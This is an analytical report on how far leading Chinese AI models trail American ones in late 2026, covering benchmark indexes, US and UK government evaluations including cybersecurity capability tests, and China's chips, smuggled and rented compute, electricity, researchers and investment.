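Lea concluded that the two models performed comparably, which is fair for LiveBench, and cautioned that such rankings shift. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth in the world, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so the 3% figure describes one unusually good model and is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

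Percentages can mislead even on a scale with no ceiling. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored 3.2% below Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, when it was 4.4 months behind. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores only 22% below Fable 5. These percentages are small because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and far below any model that people still use.

Arena ratings have this problem too. Arena is a site where people choose the better of two models' answers to the same request, and it rates the models much as chess federations rate players. Kimi K3 entered its web development ranking in first place, with a preliminary rating of 1,679. A model rated 50 points lower would be 3% behind and, under the standard chess formula, would lose about 57% of its comparisons with Kimi K3. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 2% without changing that prediction.

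Stanford University's figure of 2.7% was for March 2026, when the best Chinese model was about seven months behind on Epoch's scores. Both figures can be correct, because the percentage is how far apart the models were on one measure, while the seven months is how long ago an American company had reached the Chinese level on another. The gap in months is more relevant to deciding how much delay a safety rule could cause.

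### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a changing index

In autumn 2026 the gap seemed to widen again on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18, even though K3.1 Pro was newer than K3.

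Part of this was real, because American companies released several strong models between August and November. But Artificial Analysis also changed the index repeatedly during that time, and the older models' scores show how much difference that made.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points in July. On 4 September it introduced version 4.2 of the index. One test in that version requires models to combine evidence from long documents and gives credit for a task only if they meet every criterion. Version 4.3 made a change that is harder to compare, adding a new edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. It also added AutomationBench-AA, in which models carry out office tasks across several simulated business programs.

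Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 points in August to 51 on the new version of the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 61 to 47, according to Artificial Analysis. Neither model had got worse. Kimi K3 scored between 42 and 47, so the new scoring alone widened its gap with Opus 5 from 3 points to between 4 and 9. Two newer American models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, led with 53, which added 2 points to the gap. The new tests may therefore have widened the gap more than the new models did in that round.

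The changes were not obviously unfair to Chinese developers. Adding AutomationBench-AA should have helped Kimi K3, which had ranked first on that test in July.

The index changed again around the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October. The last scores Raschka recorded from the old version date from 24 October, and by 28 October Artificial Analysis was ranking models on version 5, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Raschka warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. On 2 November only 15 of the 110 models in his gallery had a version 5 score, so at first readers had little to compare the new scores with.

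According to Artificial Analysis, Version 5 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Tom's Hardware thought Chinese models had lost a little ground on added tests such as Omniscience, which penalises models for making things up. Most of the tests are in English. In one that counts for 15% of the total, three American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judge the quality of the work. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to limit any favour a model might show to its own family, but the panel includes no Chinese model.

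K3.1 Pro's October score and its November score of 47 are therefore on different scales, so the difference between them does not show whether Moonshot had fallen behind. Comparisons within version 5 are more reliable. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Gemini 4 Carbon in November, and any rise in the top score since October came from new American models.

The Progress Index was steadier over the same weeks. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368, a gap of 8%, compared with 28% on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 widened the gap in points on both indexes but did not add to the lag in months, because Fable 5.1 had already reached K3.1 Pro's score in September. Raschka's measure of the lag rose by 29 days between 4 November and 3 December only because 29 days had passed.

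### Tuning, and models without scores

Developers choose which results to publish at a launch, and their choice can make a model look better than it is. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, but a reader of Moonshot's results could have thought the two models were equal.

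Developers can also train for the tests. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai has strong reasons to do so, since its results on indexes like Artificial Analysis's directly affect its share price. High scores also help it raise money and keep up morale. But the article calls mild tuning the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind. American companies also train for the tests, so the effect on the gap depends on whether Chinese developers do it more.

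Epoch thinks public test scores might make the gap look smaller than it is. It notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising their public scores. If so, the lags in this section are somewhat too short.

The effect looks small for at least one model. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, but the model's ECI score of 149.24 is just under GPT-5's 150, and CAISI's own tests also placed it near GPT-5. Combining many benchmarks had already removed most of the overstatement in DeepSeek's account. The ECI and CAISI results are also close for GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the first American model to reach GLM-5.2's ECI score came out in November 2025.

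Composite scores also leave out unreleased models, as Epoch and Raschka both acknowledge. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no ECI score.

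## Tests by US and British government institutes

CAISI and UK AISI both use held-out tests alongside public ones. Between September 2025 and July 2026, they published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Each time, they found that the Chinese model was behind the leading American models, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of task.

### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI combines its benchmarks into one scale with a method based on item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams. Statisticians use the theory to estimate every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, based on which questions each student got right. A student who solves problems that most of the class got wrong is probably able, and a question that even the able students missed is probably hard. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the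 questions.

The formula, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out, gives the probability p that a model solves a task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The chance climbs towards 100% as ability rises above difficulty and falls towards zero as ability drops below it.

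The results are easier to read as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. Under this formula the odds equal e^(θ − δ), so the difficulty cancels out when we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task. A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI converts ability into points like those of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

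In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally, so a benchmark can count for more if its domain has few others. To get a lag in months, CAISI finds the American model with a similar score and compares release dates.

### The evaluations of 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found them behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

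Two months later CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, it scored 56.2% against 63.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5. It was much further behind on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, at 40.0% against 73.5%. But on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament it scored 93.1%, slightly more than GPT-5. CAISI also took the release as a sign of growing depth in Chinese AI, because more companies were producing models close to the country's best.

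CAISI called K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics, but its own cybersecurity scores only partly fit that description. The two models tied on Cybench, while on CVE-Bench, the other cybersecurity test, K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its most detailed comparison of Chinese and American models on 1 May 2026. It put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The table gives scores for V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the three American models, and GPT-5.4 mini is a small, cheap one.

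| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
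| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Estimated points | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points. CAISI's May report equates 200 points with a threefold rise in the odds, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 12.5 times V4's. Its July reports equate 400 points with a tenfold rise, which gives about 14 times. The two figures differ only because of rounding. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves 50% of the time, and about 60% of the time on one that V4 solves 10% of the time.

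The largest gap in the table, 71% against 32% on the cybersecurity test, is a fivefold difference in odds, well below a factor of 12. Averages understate the difference on individual tasks, because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither solves. CAISI estimated the 32% figure from a sample of the tasks.

V4 came close to GPT-5.5 on the mathematics tests, but these consist of high school competition problems and can no longer separate strong models. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, so a score of 96% means missing about two. A harder test might have shown a gap or confirmed that DeepSeek is unusually good at mathematics.

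### Why DeepSeek's results looked better

DeepSeek's published scores suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI did not find that DeepSeek had misreported anything. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got the same result as DeepSeek.

The disagreement is mostly about which tests to count. On five of CAISI's nine benchmarks, V4 beat Opus 4.6 or came within a point of it, which is consistent with DeepSeek's report. Opus 4.6 led by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which DeepSeek's report included. It could not have included PortBench, a private benchmark written by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

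V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. Unless OpenAI tuned its model just as heavily, V4's lower score is more likely due to PortBench being a harder test, with wider gaps between models' scores, than to tuning for the public one.

DeepSeek also acknowledged a lag in its technical report that is only two to five months shorter than CAISI's estimate, a more modest claim than its choice of benchmarks suggests.

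### What V4 costs to use

CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded the others because they either performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small chunk of text by which developers charge). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI left out PortBench because CAISI's cost method could not yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

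This comparison is useful to someone choosing between two cheap models. It can't show how much a customer would save by switching from an expensive American model, because CAISI excluded those models. Britain's AISI made that comparison for cybersecurity tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so the real costs may differ.

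### GLM-5.2 and a shorter lag

In July 2026 CAISI rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI had put V4's lag at eight months, but it changed its benchmarks between the two estimates. The July set of 15 dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, and added ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test on which GLM-5.2 did badly. It is unclear whether these changes together raised or lowered the estimated lag.

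Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as falling between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. It also scored slightly below V4 Pro, though the difference was well within the margin of error. CAISI made some effort to show GLM-5.2 at its best by using Z.ai's own instructions for the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without them.

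### Cybersecurity

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, partly to estimate how long defenders have before open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even at release. V4 Pro's lag on this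 longer exercise was therefore outside AISI's headline range, but AISI considered this evidence weaker because it had fewer such exercises than short tasks.

A four-month lag can also mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI reported scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

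On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published the results of a joint preliminary test of the model. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

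In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while two of the best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. However, the exercise had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

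These results are evidence of a large gap in hacking ability in July 2026, but they provide little evidence about K3's general ability. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and their overall cyber score for K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. Scores on that test also vary between reports. GLM-5.2 got 24% in the joint test, about three points more than CAISI had given it two weeks earlier. The institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help from those models.

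### The dispute over CAISI's neutrality

The Decoder contrasted CAISI's widening gap with the steadier one on another index and added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The suspicion is reasonable because CAISI works for the US government. Now renamed CAISSI, its official tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

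The White House has also become more involved in the centre's work. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time the centre was testing V4, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage it. Kratsios is hardly neutral; in July he accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

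*Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë*, an Albanian summary of an Associated Press (AP) investigation, reports that critics fear officials could change or soften the US AI centre's findings to suit the American technology industry. Others told the AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

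None of these reports alleges that anyone altered a score. It isn't obvious which result a politically minded official would want, since people draw opposite policy conclusions from the same lag.

CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing V4's results, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look worst. It also used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and gave every model the same token budgets and agent software. It reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, which helped rule out a faulty installation. CAISI still had discretion over which benchmarks to choose and how to weight them, and shared agent software can hold back a model that works better with its developer's own tools. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models and thought its tests probably underestimated them slightly.

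Private tests are harder to defend against sceptics because outsiders cannot repeat them. Anyone can download V4 and run GPQA-Diamond on it, but outsiders cannot run PortBench or check whether its tasks happen to favour American models. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with the centre, defended secrecy in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, arguing that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own.

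Results from other organisations can partly substitute for checking PortBench directly. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 34 points on PortBench and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, which the non-governmental ARC Prize Foundation wrote. Epoch AI also placed V4 just below GPT-5. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, though the two institutes work together and Britain is an American ally. CAISI has also reported findings unfavourable to American companies, such as V4's lower costs, only seven months after it found DeepSeek's models behind on cost. These results make it unlikely that CAISI invented the gap, but its eight-month estimate is less certain because a different mix of tests could easily change it by a month or two.

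### No new tests since August

Neither institute appears to have published a capability test of a Chinese model since August 2026. The Associated Press found that the American centre had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped. UK AISI had said it would run its full set of cybersecurity tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public, but it doesn't seem to have published any results.

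In August the White House told American companies that its new testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, The Straits Times reported. This did not necessarily prevent CAISI from testing such models, since it had tested V4 and GLM-5.2 by downloading them.

There is therefore no government estimate for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The available figure for K3.1 Pro's hacking ability comes from Moonshot itself. The company reported that the model scored 81.0% on an internal benchmark after cyber-related training data was removed, down from 90.5% for a similar version trained with that data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The 81.0% cannot be compared with K3's 32%, which comes from a different benchmark, ExploitBench.

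## Chips, electricity, researchers and money

A country's chips, electricity, researchers and money help analysts forecast the AI models it will build next. These inputs are also harder to hide than a finished model. Chip sales, for example, leave traces in customs records and company accounts.

### China's share of the world's AI chips

Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) that could do the same number of calculations per second. By this measure, about 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch used customs records for this estimate and included the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% and China 15%, but it counted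 only clusters of chips found in public data, so the difference between the two estimates doesn't prove that China's share has fallen.

Chinese companies also use chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they could use a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents in China and abroad.

| Source of the chips | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
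| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the article took as the world's supply. Without the rented chips, it is about 9%, close to Epoch's figure. A companion ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also reached 2.8 million. The two authors compared numbers only after they had finished, but the second admitted to a lot of guesswork and said both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

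The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are public companies that report their revenue. No comparable reports exist for smuggling, and cloud companies don't disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that compute equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports of chips that went missing outside China, and the other on the number of black-market sellers inside China and how much each sold.

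Public allegations of smuggling alone cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. About nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The bigger uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of all smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

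China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Estimates of rented compute vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range from 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on reported deals, to 9 million, based on all the capacity available to rent. King thought the real figure was probably near the lower end. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives examples of these deals, which were legal at the time. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwells through a Japanese company.

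Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, although ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant chips for large training runs. Events in November 2026 also suggest that rented chips matter for training.

That month the United States began requiring licences for large rentals to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware wrote that Zhipu (Z.ai) had reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The underlying Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gave a more qualified account. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and an unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. The source thought the rental rule could cause a further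 delay, from the end of the year to early 2027 or later.

The timing supports the more careful account. The rule took effect on 19 November, and some data centres already renting chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule can hardly have delayed a model due that November by much.

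Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. The person estimated that Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

### What Huawei can make

The telecoms company Huawei is also China's largest maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950.

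Some analysts rate the Ascend 950 much higher. AP's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that by some measures it was roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200, which has the computing speed of an H100 but better memory. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing speeds at different precisions, since the 950's 4-bit speed is almost the same as the H100's 8-bit speed. The version of the 950 with the best memory also comes much closer to Nvidia's older chips in memory than in computing speed.

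In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but Epoch estimates that it made 800,000. Many of those contained foreign parts, including processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so Kessler's figure may have been closer than Epoch's to what China could have made alone.

Memory is now the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies to feed data to the processor quickly. China's main producer, CXMT, is only beginning to make it in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American restrictions took effect, but Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips expected that year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 would use slower memory.

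China has more trouble with the quality of the processors themselves than with their quantity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would soon have enough capacity for Huawei's needs. But SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process fits only about half as many transistors in the same area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

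Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, that could rise to between 12 and 18 million in 2030, but even such fast growth could leave Huawei far behind Nvidia.

### Converting Ascend chips into Nvidia chips

Epoch forecasts 1,070,000 Ascend 950s and 430,000 older 910Cs for 2026. An Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead. ChinaTalk's figures imply a ratio of about 0.77.

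- 1,070,000 × 0.505 ≈ 540,000
- 430,000 × 0.77 ≈ 330,000
- Total ≈ 870,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch puts Huawei's total production for the year at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to provide 23 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.9 each. Huawei's production is therefore equivalent in computing power to about 220,000 of Nvidia's current chips, which Nvidia makes in two weeks.

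The conversion assumes that every chip runs at its rated speed. DeepSeek found that the 910C performed at 60% of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Using 0.60 instead of 0.77 would lower the total to about 800,000. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which makes it harder to keep the chips busy. But the conversion also ignores memory bandwidth, which often matters more than computing speed when a model is answering users. If we count only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's in computing power but 1.4% in bandwidth.

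China's government has also kept some Nvidia chips out. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). They amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

Market shares can hide all this because they usually count units. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 572,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted. Many of Nvidia's earlier sales in China were of the H20, a chip weakened to satisfy US rules, and ChinaTalk's figures put an H20 at only 15% of an H100. IDC's 34% share for Nvidia is also hard to reconcile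 with Huang's statement in May, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, that the company's share was zero.

### What "trained on Chinese chips" can mean

A developer may use Nvidia chips to train a model and Huawei chips to run it for customers. DeepSeek's V4 is probably an example. The company optimised it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but US officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Switching to new hardware is harder for training a model than for running one, because training can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

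Zhipu has the best-documented claim to have trained on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that it was the only notable developer to mention Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. This is good evidence that Zhipu has trained on Huawei chips, but it doesn't establish that Zhipu trained GLM-5, its flagship of early 2026, entirely on them. The reports about GLM-5.5 are a reason to doubt that, because a company that could train its best models entirely on Huawei chips in China would have little to fear from a rule on overseas rentals.

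Other claims are hard to check because developers disclose little. Hugging Face found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

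### Electricity

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy but rates the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

Plentiful electricity helps Huawei make up for slow chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A Chinese company can get that extra power more easily than an American company short of grid connections.

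However, power is useful only to a company that has chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) examines a data centre in Inner Mongolia that has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch estimated the power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and relied partly on the coloured smears that moving fans leave in those images to judge which buildings were running. At the same rate per H100-equivalent, all the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. China could supply many times that much power.

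National electricity totals also overstate how much power is available for AI. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and the country generates less per person than the United States, as Qian points out.

### Researchers

Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, a Carnegie Endowment study found. Stories about Chinese scientists leaving America for companies such as Moonshot and Tencent therefore give a misleading impression of an exodus. Qian, who cites the study, adds that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. American companies depend heavily on this talent, so a change in visa policy could hurt them.

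The study measures whether an older group stayed. It can't show how many younger researchers never left China, and DeepSeek has relied largely on people trained there.

Chinese laboratories are also small. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, but it was building models within months of the frontier, so headcount is a weak guide to what a laboratory can do. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of the American level, and thinks the shortage of compute also deters researchers because it leaves them less room to try new ideas.

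### Money

According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Goldman Sachs projected that the five largest American cloud and internet companies would make capital investments of about $764 billion in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion it projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Both totals include non-AI spending, and the Chinese total may leave out much of the compute that companies rent abroad.

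Huawei chips also provide less compute per dollar. At the prices Epoch assumes, Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, though the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies also have less income to spend. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

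### Publications and patents

Heffernan reports that China holds about 74% of granted AI patents in recent counts and publishes the most AI papers. Allison and Schmidt used similar numbers in 2020 to argue that China was catching up.

A country's patent count depends on the rules and rewards for filing as well as on the quality of the ideas. Chinese applicants file fewer than 10% of their patent applications abroad, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), so most have only had to meet Chinese standards. Heffernan says China leads in citations, while MUFG says American patents and publications receive significantly more citations worldwide.

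Publication counts show that China has a large and active research community. They are a weaker measure of frontier work, because companies keep many of their best methods secret. A laboratory that stopped publishing to protect a breakthrough would lower its country's count.

### Why a sevenfold compute gap becomes a gap of months

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but most recent estimates put the best Chinese models only four to nine months behind. The rapid growth of compute helps reconcile these figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the world's AI compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a sevenfold lead is about 20 months of growth.

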